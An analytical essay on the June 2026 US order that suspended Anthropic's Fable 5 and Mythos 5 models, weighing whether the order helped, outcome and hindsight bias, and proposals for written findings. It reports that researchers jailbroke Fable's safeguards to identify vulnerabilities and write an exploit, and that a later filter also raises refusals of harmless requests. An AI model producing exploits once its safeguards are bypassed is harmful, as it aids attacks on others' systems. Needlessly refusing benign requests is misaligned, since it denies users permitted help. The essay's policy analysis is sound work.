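On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code exploiting one. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from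 everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

The order limited access to finished models and didn't stop any training, so it was a pause only in the broad sense. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it didn't count as a restricted release in the expert panel's forecasts because the models had already been released.

Two days after the models returned, Cody (2026) judged in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order had done little for national security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had broadly the same abilities, remained available. Part of this counterfactual claim can be tested. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried could write the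 same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the test.

Cody's conclusion is broader than the test supports. The test shows only that attackers gained almost nothing from the jailbreak in the report. An attacker who found a much broader jailbreak could have used the underlying model's full abilities, which were greater than GPT-5.5's. Cody notes that an earlier Mythos model completed a simulated attack on a company's network more often than GPT-5.5, which succeeded once in ten attempts. The order could have prevented a serious attack if someone would otherwise have found such a jailbreak in those 19 days. That seems unlikely to me in so short a time, but the comparison with other models doesn't rule it out.

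We also cannot assume that the order never caused an attack. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, points out that the same tools help both attackers and defenders. If a defender missed a flaw because Mythos was offline, the withdrawal may have caused a break-in. Monotonicity then fails, and we can only give a range.

We also have to decide what else would have been different without the order. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The company might well have trained it anyway, because Amazon's report would still have existed. Anthropic also agreed to detect security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and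 the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes a White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If the official is right, the order may have led to some of these promises. Anthropic would presumably disagree, since it says that it had already worked closely with the government for weeks.

Backtracking would add a dispute over why the government acted. The Council on Foreign Relations lists as possible causes the jailbreak, the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, and a claim that the company had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Someone who infers from the absence of an order that there was no jailbreak will imagine a safer June than someone who infers that there was no quarrel. Holding the past fixed avoids this dispute because all three possible causes stay as they were.

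### Was it wise, and did it help?

A decision can be wise even if it makes no difference, and a foolish one can still turn out well. Suppose that an alarm occurs in the running example, and that the harms of a pause are as bad as 5 points of added risk. Pausing is clearly right, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 20 points. But if a pause never causes a catastrophe, it changes the outcome in only 20 of every 100 such worlds. In 30 others a catastrophe happens despite the pause, and in the remaining 50 there would have been none anyway. A government that rightly pauses will therefore look ineffective in 30 percent of cases, and critics can call the pause unnecessary in the other 70 percent because no catastrophe happens.

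Psychologists call the habit of judging a decision by its result *outcome bias*. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. People rated the decision better when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

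Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know the result misremember what they expected. Tetlock describes a study in which some forecasters tried to recall their earlier predictions, while others first thought about how events could have gone differently. The second group remembered more accurately. Before judging a pause, a reviewer could likewise write down how a catastrophe might have happened, or how one might have been avoided.

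Whether the June order was wise depends on what officials knew on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the threat, and the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also says that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of abilities, and that GPT-5.5 could already do what the report described. So the main argument against the order was available that day, though the fuller tests came later. On this evidence, a short delay to check the claim would have been better than an immediate recall.

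But that is one side's account. The government has not publicly identified a specific threat, and it may have had information that Anthropic lacked. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Without a standard or a statement of the evidence, later critics can't tell whether any mistake came from the officials' information or from their judgment.

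The Atlantic Council's article proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The article recommends this for accountability, but the record would also help protect the decision from being judged in hindsight. The record would be even more useful if officials had to include their estimates of the risk with and without the order, since nobody can honestly reconstruct those once the outcome is known.
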